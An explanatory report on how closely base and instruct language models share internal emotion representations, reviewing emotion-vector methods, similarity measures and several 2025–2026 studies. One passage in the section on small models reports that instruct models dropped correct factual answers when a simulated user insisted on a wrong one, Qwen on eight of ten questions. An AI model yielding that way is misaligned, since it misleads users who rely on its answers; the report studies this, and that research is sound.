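# Base and instruct versions of a language model: how far their internal representations match, and what RLHF changes

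## What are base and instruct models, and how are their internal representations compared?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train these models in two phases. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which includes all later training, turns the base model into an instruct model (called a "tuned" or "chat" model in some papers), which answers questions and follows requests.

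The instruct model starts as a copy of the base model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers can attribute differences between the two models to post-training. To find these differences, they can run the same text through both and compare the numbers each network computes internally. In 2026, several researchers did this for emotion concepts such as happy, guilty and afraid, and found that the two models arrange them in almost the same way. The significance of this finding depends on how "arrange" and "same" are defined.

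### How a base model becomes an instruct model

During pretraining, the network's only task is to predict the next token in text that people wrote, such as fiction, news, conversations and forum threads. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, argue that keeping track of emotions probably helps with this task, since a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. But pretraining doesn't teach the network the habit of answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator, internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through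 post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the training text now consists only of prompts with well-written responses. Lambert describes the effect as largely one of format: after this stage, putting a fixed sequence of marker tokens around the user's text is enough to make the model answer it instead of continuing it.

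Preference tuning works on whole responses. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, first uses these comparisons to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, trained further to output a single number for how good a response is. The language model then generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the reward as a hidden quantity that noisy and sometimes conflicting human judgements reveal only in part. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains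 the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse responses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the newest training stage. It uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, so the score no longer depends on a model of human preferences.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes pretraining and a "mid-training" phase on specialized data for the base model, then supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards for the instruct model. Strictly speaking, this process includes preference tuning but not RLHF, so attributing the whole difference between the base and instruct models to "RLHF" uses the term loosely. One base can also have several descendants. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a single base model that was trained into a Think version for step-by-step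 reasoning, an Instruct version for short direct answers, and an RL-Zero version that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Some base models, such as that of Qwen 3 32B, are not public, so nobody outside the company can compare them with their instruct versions.

### The residual stream and its directions

All of these models are transformers, stacks of layers that update a list of numbers at each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In this report, an activation is the residual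 stream at one layer and one token. In Google's Gemma 2 models, an activation has 2,304 entries at the smallest size and 4,608 at the largest.

A list of 4,608 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 4,608 dimensions. The dot product measures how far the arrow extends along a chosen direction, which is itself a list of 4,608 numbers, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because layers read the stream linearly, a later layer can easily pick up this quantity. Much interpretability work assumes that networks represent a concept as roughly such a direction. On this view, how sad a passage is corresponds to how far its activations extend along a "sad" direction. Researchers call a direction used this way a probe. They can also add it to the residual stream while the model is running, which they call steering, and watch whether the output changes accordingly.

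### How to make an emotion vector

The method comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied it to base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 first wrote short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total in Hollowell's set. Every emotion has the same 100 topics because if the angry stories were all about traffic and the calm ones about gardens, the "angry" direction would partly represent traffic.

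Next, the researcher runs each story through the model and records the activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way up. The researcher averages these activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for that emotion, which gives one mean activation per emotion, m_e. Hollowell gave base and instruct models identical raw text, without the marker tokens that normally set off a user's message, so that a difference in formatting could not be mistaken for a difference between models.

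The mean m_e mostly reflects things that have nothing to do with the emotion, such as the fact that the text is English and is a story. Those parts are common to all 171 means, and subtraction removes them:

v_e = m_e − mean(m)

Here mean(m) is the average of the m_e over all emotions, and v_e is the emotion vector. A rough calculation shows why subtracting mean(m) matters. Suppose every mean consists of a shared part of length 10 plus an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, and the individual parts for happy and sad point in opposite directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Before subtraction, the cosine between the happy and sad means is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or .98, so they look nearly identical. If subtraction removes only the shared part, the cosine becomes −1.

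In real models, activations on different texts do share a large component, though its size varies. The usual measure is anisotropy, the mean cosine between activations on unrelated sentences. A value near 1 means that all activations point in almost the same direction, whatever the text. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) computes anisotropy from twenty plain statements such as "Today is Tuesday."

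The last step is meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion from the emotion vectors. The researcher runs emotionally neutral dialogues through the model (Hollowell used 500) and finds the principal components of the resulting activations, the directions along which they vary most. The researcher then keeps enough of the top components to account for half the variance and subtracts each emotion vector's projection onto them. If u_1, u_2, … are the kept components, each of length 1, then v_e becomes v_e − Σ (u_k·v_e) u_k. The researcher does this separately for each model, using its own activations on the neutral dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without this step.

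Because of the subtraction, the vectors of a complete set add up to zero. A "happy" vector therefore measures how happy stories differ from the average across the listed emotions, and a different list would give a somewhat different vector. Jeong's method uses 21 categories, including "neutral", takes the activation at the last token of each passage instead of an average, skips the cleanup, and picks for each model the layer where the emotions are furthest apart. Results can be sensitive to these choices, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable.

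### Three meanings of "the same representation"

Base and instruct models behave differently, so something inside them must differ. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that if two networks give different outputs on the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer alone accounts for the difference. A high similarity score is not evidence against this, because every measure ignores some kinds of change by design, and two models can score as identical on one measure and far apart on another. For emotion vectors, "the same representation" can mean the same direction, arrangement, or strength.

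The same direction means that the base model's vector for "guilty" and the instruct model's vector for "guilty" point the same way in the space of activations. One tests it with the direct cosine between the two. For unrelated models this number says very little. As Elhage and colleagues explain, nothing in a transformer's architecture ties a meaning to any particular coordinate of the residual stream: one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Two models that started training from different random weights may well have settled on different coordinates, and models of different widths don't even have lists of equal length. An instruct model is a special case because it inherits its coordinates from the base. Fine-tuning would have to turn all those matrices together to lose them, and there is no obvious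 reason why it should. (In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary even in a single model. The Anthropic paper *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* confirms that some of them carry special significance and provisionally blames the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.)

Two models have the same arrangement of emotions if their emotion vectors stand in the same relations to one another, even if the whole cluster points in a different direction in each model. To test this, a researcher computes the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors within each model. The resulting similarity table describes that model's emotion geometry. Papers often store distances instead and call the table a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The researcher then correlates the matching entries of the two tables. This method is called representational similarity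 analysis and comes from neuroscience. It never compares a base model vector directly with an instruct model vector, so the two models don't need to share a coordinate system.

Procrustes alignment tests arrangement by another route. It looks for the rotation (reflections count too) that carries one set of vectors as closely as possible onto the other:

minimum over Q of ‖VQ − V′‖

The rows of V and V′ are the emotion vectors of the two models, Q is any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. The minimum is the mismatch that no rotation or reflection can remove. Correlating tables gives one number for the whole set, whereas Procrustes gives a remainder for each emotion, so researchers can see which ones moved. If the best fit needs very little rotation, the two models' emotion vectors also point in nearly the same directions.

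*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a good measure should ignore rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not every invertible linear map, since such maps can also stretch or shear the space. As Klabunde and colleagues relay, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map will generally rate any two sets of items as equivalent when the space has more dimensions than items. With 171 emotions in 4,608 dimensions, such a measure would show perfect agreement between almost any two models.

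A concept has the same strength in both models if it is present to the same degree when they process the same text. Projection measures this by computing how far the activation on that text extends along v_e. The activation shift is the change in this measurement from base to instruct on the same text. Hollowell measures strength similarly, but uses a cosine instead of a length and averages it over neutral dialogues. Strength can change while arrangement stays the same, as the algebra below shows.

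### Four emotions as an example

As an example, the vectors for four emotions from a larger set might have the following cosines. The numbers are invented, and the pairs are ranked from most to least similar.

| Pair | Base cosine | Base rank | Instruct cosine | Instruct rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy–calm | .60 | 1 | .55 | 1 |
| sad–angry | .30 | 2 | .33 | 2 |
| calm–sad | −.10 | 3 | −.05 | 3 |
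| happy–angry | −.40 | 4 | −.48 | 5 |
| happy–sad | −.50 | 5 | −.45 | 4 |
| calm–angry | −.70 | 6 | −.66 | 6 |

The four vectors must come from a larger set. If they were the whole set, they would sum to zero, and if they were also of equal length, the three cosines involving "happy" would sum to −1. In the base column, those cosines sum to −.30.

The pattern resembles one from psychology. When people rate emotion words, two scales account for most of the differences, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is). Happy and calm are both pleasant, sad and angry are both unpleasant, and each of those pairs has a positive cosine. Calm and angry differ on both scales and have the lowest cosine. In real models, researchers look for these scales by finding the main axes along which the emotion vectors vary and comparing each emotion's position on them with human ratings.

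Every cosine changes between the two columns, by .03 to .08, but only one pair of ranks swaps places. In the base model, happy is less similar to sad than to angry; in the instruct model it is the other way round. Spearman correlation, the measure Jeong uses, compares ranks only. With n pairs and rank differences D it is

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = .943

Hollowell's main comparison instead takes the cosine between the two columns of numbers, which is .994 for the same data. Both figures are correct and describe the same pair of models, so a reader who sees .94 in one paper and .99 in another can't conclude that the second pair is more alike.

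The number of emotions also affects how much a change in ranking lowers the correlation. With only six pairs, swapping two that are next to each other in rank lowers it by .057. Jeong's 21 categories give 210 pairs, and Hollowell's 171 emotions give 14,535. With 210 pairs, the same swap lowers the correlation by only about a millionth, so a drop to .95 or .92 means that many pairs have changed places or some have moved a long way.

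### Changes that leave the table untouched

Suppose post-training adds one fixed vector d to every activation, whatever the text. Each emotion's mean becomes m_e + d, and the mean over all emotions becomes mean(m) + d. Subtracting one from the other gives

(m_e + d) − (mean(m) + d) = m_e − mean(m) = v_e

The emotion vectors are unchanged. The cleanup doesn't reintroduce d, because principal components describe variation around the average and d shifts only the average. The similarity table is therefore identical, Procrustes alignment leaves no residual, and even without alignment, the cosine between the base and instruct vectors is 1 for every emotion.

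The readings on actual texts do change. If x is the base model's activation on some text, the instruct model's activation is x + d, and

(x + d)·v_e = x·v_e + d·v_e

Adding d changes every text's reading on each emotion by d·v_e. If the four vectors above are scaled to length 1 and d is 0.2 times the calm vector, the base cosines give shifts of +.20 for calm, +.12 for happy, −.02 for sad and −.14 for angry. Every text would then have higher calm and happy readings and a lower angry reading in the instruct model than in its base, but the two similarity tables would still match perfectly. Subtracting each model's own average activation before taking the readings also hides d. Hollowell reports readings both with and without that subtraction, and only those without it can show the shift.

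The table also doesn't show uniform changes of scale, because a cosine doesn't depend on length. If tuning halved the length of every emotion vector, an angry story would stand out from the average half as far as before, but every entry in the table would stay the same. Procrustes alignment in the form given above would reflect the change, but Hollowell's map between models would not, because it includes a rescaling factor for the whole set.

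Then there is rotation. Let tuning turn every activation x into Rx, where R is a rotation of the entire space. Means and differences of means rotate along with the activations, so v_e becomes Rv_e. A rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, which gives

(Rv_i)·(Rv_j) = v_iᵀRᵀRv_j = v_i·v_j

Applying the same orthogonal matrix R to every emotion vector leaves their lengths and every cosine in the table unchanged. Procrustes finds R, undoes it and gives a perfect fit. The direct cosine between a vector's old and new versions does detect the change. Because the 171 emotion vectors span at most 171 of the 4,608 dimensions, R could move all of them into dimensions that none of them occupied before. The old and new tables would then correlate at 1, while the direct cosine between the old and new vectors would be 0 for "guilty" and every other emotion.

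Whether projection detects the rotation depends on which model the probe vectors come from. If the researcher extracts new vectors from the rotated instruct model, the reading is (Rx)·(Rv_e), which equals x·v_e, so the model appears unchanged. If the researcher applies the base model's vectors to the instruct model, the reading is (Rx)·v_e, and a probe that worked well on the base model can miss the emotion entirely.

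## How closely do emotion vectors match between the base and instruct versions of a model?

Emotion vectors match very closely between the base and instruct versions of most models that researchers have compared. In the widest comparison, Jeong built similarity tables for both versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In five of the six, the two versions' tables correlate at .918 or higher. But much of that agreement doesn't depend on one model being trained from the other, since instruct models from different families correlate at .834 on average by the same measure.

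### Five pairs of small models

Jeong's study uses short passages that describe an emotion in the third person. Jeong chose these over text written by the models themselves, because writing in character could mix a model's representation of an emotion with its representation of a role. Every model processes the same passages at the same numerical precision. The correlations compare the ranks of the 210 cosines in each table.

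| Model | Layer read (base, instruct) | Standard deviation of the cosines (base, instruct) | Correlation between the two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 13, 13 of 32 | .097, .093 | .985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15, 15 of 28 | .127, .130 | .975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12, 12 of 32 | .096, .106 | .950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13, 11 of 24 | .123, .118 | .922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11, 11 of 28 | .104, .103 | .918 |

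Jeong gives the mean of the five correlations as .927, but the listed values average .950. The sixth pair, Gemma 3 1B, has a correlation of only .190, and Jeong considers its base model's table too unreliable for any comparison.

Post-training left both the order and the spread of the cosines nearly unchanged. A rank correlation measures only order, so it would stay the same if all the cosines in a table moved farther from their average without changing order. Such a change would increase their standard deviation, which changes by at most .010 in any of the five pairs.

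Jeong compares the versions at the layer where the emotion vectors have the lowest average cosine, taking the emotions to be furthest apart there. This average is a poor guide to where a model separates emotions best. The 21 vectors sum to zero, so if they had equal lengths, their average cosine would be −1/20 however the emotions were arranged. The average can therefore differ between layers only because the lengths are unequal. In four of the five pairs, Jeong used the same layer for both versions, which keeps the comparison fair. The layers differ for the two versions of SmolLM2, which may explain some of the mismatch in that pair. Llama 3.2 has the lowest correlation of the five even though Jeong read both versions at layer 11.

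### How much two separately trained models agree

The five instruct models form ten pairs, with correlations ranging from .742 for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to .919 for Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1. The two Llamas are successive releases from one developer. Excluding the Llama pair, the average correlation is about .82.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other set accounts for. On average, one instruct model's table accounts for about 70% of the variation in another's, while the table of a model's own base accounts for about 90%. Most of the match comes from an arrangement that all of these models share. Only the part of the correlation above about .83 is evidence that an instruct model kept something particular to its own base.

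If post-training completely erased the base model's arrangement of emotions and the instruct model then learned a new one from ordinary text, the two versions' tables should still correlate at around .83, as they do for models from different families. A correlation of that size between base and instruct would therefore not be evidence that any of the original arrangement survived. The correlations for Mistral and Qwen are far higher. The result for Llama 3.2 is harder to interpret, because its instruct version correlates about equally with its own base (.918) and with the instruct version of Llama 3.1 (.919), a model with more than twice as many parameters and a wider residual stream. The two Llama base models correlate almost as strongly, at .910. Jeong concludes that post-training leaves an already organized emotion geometry essentially unchanged. The Llama 3.2 results are consistent with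 that conclusion, but also with a moderate rearrangement.

It is not known why separately trained models agree so well. Jeong lists three possible explanations: predicting text may lead any model to this arrangement, the models' training data may overlap, or the arrangement may come from how English expresses emotion. The study doesn't distinguish between them. The agreement could also come from the passages, since all the models read the same ones. If the "guilty" passages happen to involve families and the "proud" ones careers, that difference affects every model's table and raises every correlation. This would matter most with few passages per emotion, but the paper is unclear about how many there were. Its methods section describes several per emotion, while an appendix mentions 21 labelled passages, which would be one each.

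The cross-family figure may also be too low because Jeong read the models at different relative depths. Qwen 2.5 was read at 54% of its depth and Llama 3.1 at 38%, the widest gap among the instruct models, and those two have the lowest correlation. The two Llamas, read at nearly the same relative depth, have the highest. Ten pairs are too few to establish that depth is the cause. But if reading all the models at similar depths raised the agreement between families, shared origin would explain less of the agreement between base and instruct versions.

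The study doesn't measure how closely repeated results from a single model match. Jeong writes that the correlations between families would be high even for repeated runs of one model with different random seeds, but doesn't report any such runs. A simpler baseline would be to split the passages for each emotion into two halves, build a table from each half in the base model, and correlate the two tables. One could then replace the second table with the instruct model's table for the same half and see whether the correlation drops. If the two base tables correlated at only .92, noise of that size could hide a real change. If they correlated at .99 and the correlation fell to .92 with the instruct table, the drop would clearly be due to tuning. Significance tests don't replace this comparison, because each emotion appears in 20 of the 210 cosines and the entries therefore aren't independent.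 Jeong doesn't base the interpretation on a p-value for that reason.

A close match between tables is also weak evidence that two models behave alike. Jeong compared the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on ten factual questions that each model had first answered correctly. A simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen gave in on eight questions and Llama on two, yet their emotion tables correlate at .813. Jeong infers that such differences in behaviour arise in later processing that draws on a shared representation of emotion. That may be right, but holding to a fact under pressure isn't obviously an emotional behaviour, so there was no strong reason to expect the emotion tables to reflect it.

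### The same arrangement in a larger base model

Jeong's models are small and the list of emotions is short. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested the full set of 171 emotions on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and compared the results with those Sofroniew and colleagues had published for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model. If post-training arranges emotions by pleasantness and activation, a base model shouldn't show that arrangement.

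Gemma's emotion vectors are arranged similarly to Claude's. The main axis of variation accounts for 26.7% of the variance in Gemma and about 27% in Claude, and the second axis accounts for 13.4% and about 14%. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, position along Gemma's first axis correlates with rated pleasantness at .72 (.81 in Claude), and position along its second correlates with rated arousal at .67 (.66 in Claude). Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as either of Gemma's.

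The arousal result is the less robust of the two. It appeared only in the later layers, and arousal no longer aligned with the second axis when Hollowell computed the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone. Hollowell therefore doesn't count it as replicated, despite the near-identical correlation.

The emotions also fall into similar groups in the two models. Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that starts from random positions and can produce different clusters each time. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Over 50 runs, Gemma's clusters scored .660 on average against Claude's published ones and .686 against one another. So Claude's grouping differs from Gemma's by little more than Gemma's differs from run to run. Joy, anger and fear came out most consistently.

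This is good evidence that pretraining is enough to produce the arrangement. It can't say what post-training adds, because Claude and Gemma differ in developer, architecture and training data as well as in training stage. The lower correlation with pleasantness could come from any of these, or from chance, since with 45 emotions the 95% interval around Gemma's .72 runs from .54 to .85 and includes Claude's value. (Hollowell's six-model Gemma 2 study does compare base models with their own instruct versions.)

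Hollowell's replication also suggests why unrelated models agree. In Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer has put the words into context, the correlation with rated pleasantness is already .48, and neighbouring emotions and emotion families are recognizable. The correlation with rated arousal is only .18 there and rises through the layers. A fair part of the emotion structure is therefore present in the embeddings, and two models that have learned the same word meanings will share it whatever their later training.

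### Whether tuning makes emotions easier to read out

Another way to compare the two versions is to train a classifier to identify the emotion a text expresses from a model's activations, and test whether the classifier is more accurate before or after tuning. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) did this for seven models, using about 400,000 Reddit comments and similar synthetic texts in seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. For each model, they trained a small neural network to predict the category from the final layer's activation at the last token. Random guessing would be right one time in seven, an accuracy of .143.

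The tuned models were tested twice, once on the same bare text as the base models and once with the chat template's marker tokens.

| Model | Base, bare text | Tuned, bare text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | .691 | .704 | .717 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | .731 | .734 | .751 |
| Qwen3 4B | .739 | .751 | .787 |
| Qwen3 8B | .757 | .765 | .806 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .735 | .717 | .740 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .755 | .715 | .767 |
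| Llama 3.1 8B | .761 | .737 | .772 |

Zhang and Zhong conclude that tuning sharpens emotional representations, but their results support this only in part. Without the chat template, the classifier's accuracy rises slightly in all four Qwen3 models and falls in all three Llama models, by as much as 4 points, although the paper claims a gain in every model. With the template, all seven tuned models beat their bases, but this comparison changes the input as well as the model. The template adds tokens after the user's text, so the classifier is applied at a position where the model has processed the whole message and is about to reply. That alone could make the emotion easier to detect.

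Some of the bare-text differences are too small to interpret. With roughly 3,000 test texts per category, the gain of about a quarter of a point for Qwen3 1.7B is within sampling error. The drops in the Llama models are too large to be sampling error, though retraining the classifier might change the figures somewhat. The results may also be biased towards Qwen, because a Qwen3 model supplied all the emotion labels. In the two tuned models that Zhang and Zhong probed at several depths, emotions were clearest before the final layer, with accuracy peaking halfway up in one and three quarters of the way up in the other.

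The classifier accuracies before and after tuning are close, which fits with the high correlations between similarity tables. The accuracies are weaker evidence of a match, because a new classifier is trained for each model and would adapt even if tuning had rearranged the emotions considerably.

### A pain direction in 25 models

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a single direction that represents pain, broadly defined to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They used 11 base and 14 instruct models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including ten matched pairs. Their 200 sentences cover five categories of pain and five of controls, such as fear without harm or bodily sensations that don't hurt. The pain direction is the mean activation on the pain sentences minus the mean on the controls, after a cleanup much like the one for emotion vectors.

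Tagliabue and colleagues tested how well the direction separates pain sentences from controls by measuring how far each sentence's activation extends along it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence extends further than a randomly chosen control, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 25 models score between .93 and 1.00 on naturally worded sentences, and between .87 and .98 on rigid templates that vary only a word or two. Base models do about as well as instruct models, which Tagliabue and colleagues take as a sign that the direction forms during pretraining.

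Scores this near the maximum leave little room for base and instruct models to differ. Word meanings alone also account for much of the result, and any competent language model, tuned or not, will pass the part of the test that they can solve. When Tagliabue and colleagues applied the same method to static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, they got an AUC of .84 to .88 on held-out sentences. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that word vectors scored .82 to .88 at telling pain sentences from everyday statements, but only .66 to .71 at telling pain sentences from sentences about intense positive experiences.

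Another experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues is harder to explain by vocabulary. They wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, rejects or manipulates the model, and in others the user is suffering. In all 25 models, mistreatment of the model activates the pain direction more than the user's suffering does, by about one standard deviation on average. Static word vectors show a much smaller gap, and in one case the reverse. The base models, which read the conversations as plain transcripts, show the same pattern as the instruct models, so the pattern can't depend on assistant training. It is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers measured the activation just before the model's reply, and they acknowledge that the direction might track the pain of whoever speaks next.

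Base and instruct models differ most clearly in their output. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the residual stream while the models continued neutral sentences. As the strength of this addition increased, both kinds of model moved from expressing vague discomfort to making statements of worthlessness and failure. But the words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of the instruct models' continuations and 0.8% of the base models'.

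### A possible reorganization in Llama 3 8B

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) provides the main evidence against a close match. Keeman studied the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using two sets of text. The first contains 80 crowdsourced descriptions that include emotion words. The second contains 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words. One, for example, describes a table laid for two with one plate untouched and an urn beside it. The vignettes cover eight emotions, each in three topic domains, with four vignettes for each combination of emotion and domain.

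Classifiers identified the emotion about equally well in base and instruct models. In Llama 3 8B, they reached an AUC of 1.000 in both versions on the texts with emotion words. On the vignettes, they reached .988 in the base model and .981 in the instruct model. All three base models scored slightly higher than their instruct versions on the vignettes, as the Llama base models did on Zhang and Zhong's bare text, but the differences are small.

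The geometry looked quite different in the base and instruct versions. Keeman compared texts across the two sets and measured how much more similar their activations are when the emotion is the same. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the average cosine is .956 for the same emotion and .945 for different ones, a gap of .011. In the instruct version, the figures are .887 and .780, a gap of .107. (A later table in the paper gives the base gap as .001, which doesn't match these cosines.) Clustering scores also show that the base model's activations group mainly by whether a text contains emotion words, while the instruct model's group mainly by emotion. Keeman concludes that tuning reorganizes emotion representations that pretraining had already built.

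Taken at face value, Keeman's gap doesn't contradict the .950 that Jeong found for Llama 3.1 8B, a later release of the same size. The gap depends on how much a text's emotion matters relative to its style. Jeong used only one style of text, and the order of similarities among emotions could stay the same even if emotion came to matter more relative to style.

The tenfold difference is partly an effect of scale, however. Even texts about different emotions have a cosine of .945 in the base model, so these activations still contain the large shared component that is subtracted to compute emotion vectors. Dividing each gap by its maximum possible value, 1 minus the different-emotion cosine, roughly corrects for this. The result is .011/.055, or .20, for the base model and .107/.220, or .49, for the instruct model, which is about two and a half times as large.

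The result doesn't hold in the other two models. In Gemma 2 9B the effect is reversed, with a gap of .015 in the base model and −.002 in the instruct model, and the base model's activations, rather than the instruct model's, group mainly by emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, the activations of both versions group by style, and their clustering scores barely differ. Keeman calls the geometric results exploratory because four vignettes per domain give the tests little statistical power. None of the 48 tests of whether vignettes about the same emotion cluster across topics was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

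Layer depth may be a simpler explanation for the whole pattern than tuning. Keeman read each model at the layer where its own classifier did best. On the texts with emotion words, the classifiers were so close to perfect that several layers nearly tied for best. The best layer was 32 for Llama 3 8B instruct but 18 for its base, and 22 for Gemma 2 9B instruct but 33 for its base. If the cosines come from these layers, the version read at the deeper layer has the stronger grouping by emotion in both families. For Llama 3.2 1B, the layers were 11 and 12, and the two versions look alike. Depth would then account for all three results without any effect of tuning. Reading both versions of each model at the same layer would test this.

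## Are the differences larger than measurement noise?

The differences between base and instruct models exceed measurement noise in Gemma 2, though they are small. Hollowell's six-model study scores how closely each model matches itself when the stories change, a baseline that Jeong's study lacks. Every model matches itself slightly better than it matches any other, but the scores between models all stay above .99. Hollowell also set thresholds in advance for how large a change had to be to count, and none of the changes that tuning made at the layer under study was large enough. However, those thresholds were too high, and a better calculation shows several small shifts that tuning probably caused.

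### Six models and a written plan

Google released Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each size in a base and an instruct version. Hollowell ran the same 205,200 stories through all six models and read both versions of each size at the same layer: 17 of 26 in the 2B models, 28 of 42 in the 9B models and 31 of 46 in the 27B models. A difference in depth therefore can't explain any difference between base and instruct here, though it may explain Keeman's results. Google trained the 27B model from scratch but the two smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions, so the sizes differ in more than their number of parameters.

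On 20 July 2026, before extracting emotion vectors from five of the six models, Hollowell locked a preregistration. It listed the measures, the predicted direction of change for each, and for most of them a floor (the smallest change that would count as an effect). Hollowell already had the results for base 27B from the earlier replication, so the predictions were not blind to that model.

Five days later, Hollowell decided which measures to group together when correcting for multiple tests, and how to test a few of them. By then Hollowell had every model's measured values but had not yet graded any comparison. Hollowell could already have worked out the differences from those values, so these choices deserve less trust than the floors and the predicted directions.

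### Comparing a model with itself

Hollowell compares two models by the cosine between their similarity tables, treating each table as one long list of numbers. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a neuroscience methods paper, explains that this measure ignores overall scale, so a table and a uniformly rescaled copy of it still score 1.

Each table comes from a finite sample of stories, and another sample would give slightly different cosines, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, so they estimate a noise ceiling, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* defines as the performance the true model would achieve on noisy data.

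Hollowell built a similar reference by resampling. For each emotion, the procedure draws 1,200 stories at random, with replacement, from that emotion's 1,200, then recomputes all 171 vectors and the whole similarity table. Hollowell made 1,000 replicates of each model this way, paired them off, and scored the 500 pairs the same way as pairs of different models.

In every model, 95% of the replicate pairs agree at .9976 or higher. Hollowell made nine comparisons between models. Three were between the base and instruct versions of the same size, and six were between different sizes at the same stage of training. All nine scores are below .9976, ranging from .9917 to .9964.

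Cosines this close to 1 are hard to judge by eye. If a and b are the two tables as lists, each scaled to length 1, then

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos)

The square root of this is the root-mean-square difference between matching entries, as a fraction of the root-mean-square entry. The cosine of .9976 between two samples of stories corresponds to a difference of 7%, and the cosines of .9964 to .9917 between models correspond to differences of 8% to 13%. The most similar models therefore differ slightly more than the two samples do, and the least similar differ almost twice as much as the samples.

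The reference probably overestimates the noise. All six models were given the same stories, so an odd story tends to distort both tables in a comparison in the same way. The replicates use independently drawn stories, so they lack this shared error and should differ more than two identical models given the same stories would. The real models differ even more than the replicates, which is therefore stronger evidence that their differences exceed measurement noise.

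But resampling stories doesn't cover every source of variation. All the replicates use the same 100 topics, and each model's replicates reuse a single set of cleanup directions specific to that model. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from the cleanup rather than from how the models represent emotions. Numerical rounding matters much less. Hollowell extracted some vectors at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and the mean cosine between the two versions was .999994 or better at every model size.

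### Axes, families and a prediction for unseen emotions

Hollowell separately compared the models' valence and arousal axes, which the similarity table does not single out. Together, these axes account for 40% to 45% of the variance among each model's emotion vectors, and they give each emotion a position in a plane. The disparity is the mismatch that remains after Procrustes alignment of two models' planes, where 0 means a perfect fit.

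For replicates of the same model, 95% of pairs have a disparity of .0070 or less. Eight of the nine comparisons between models have disparities of .016 to .049, roughly two to seven times that limit. The ninth, between the 9B and 27B instruct models, is within the noise at .0048. The best-fitting rotation never exceeds 2.2 degrees, so the axes as a whole hardly turn and the mismatch comes from individual emotions changing position. Guilt and remorse are among the emotions that tuning moves furthest.

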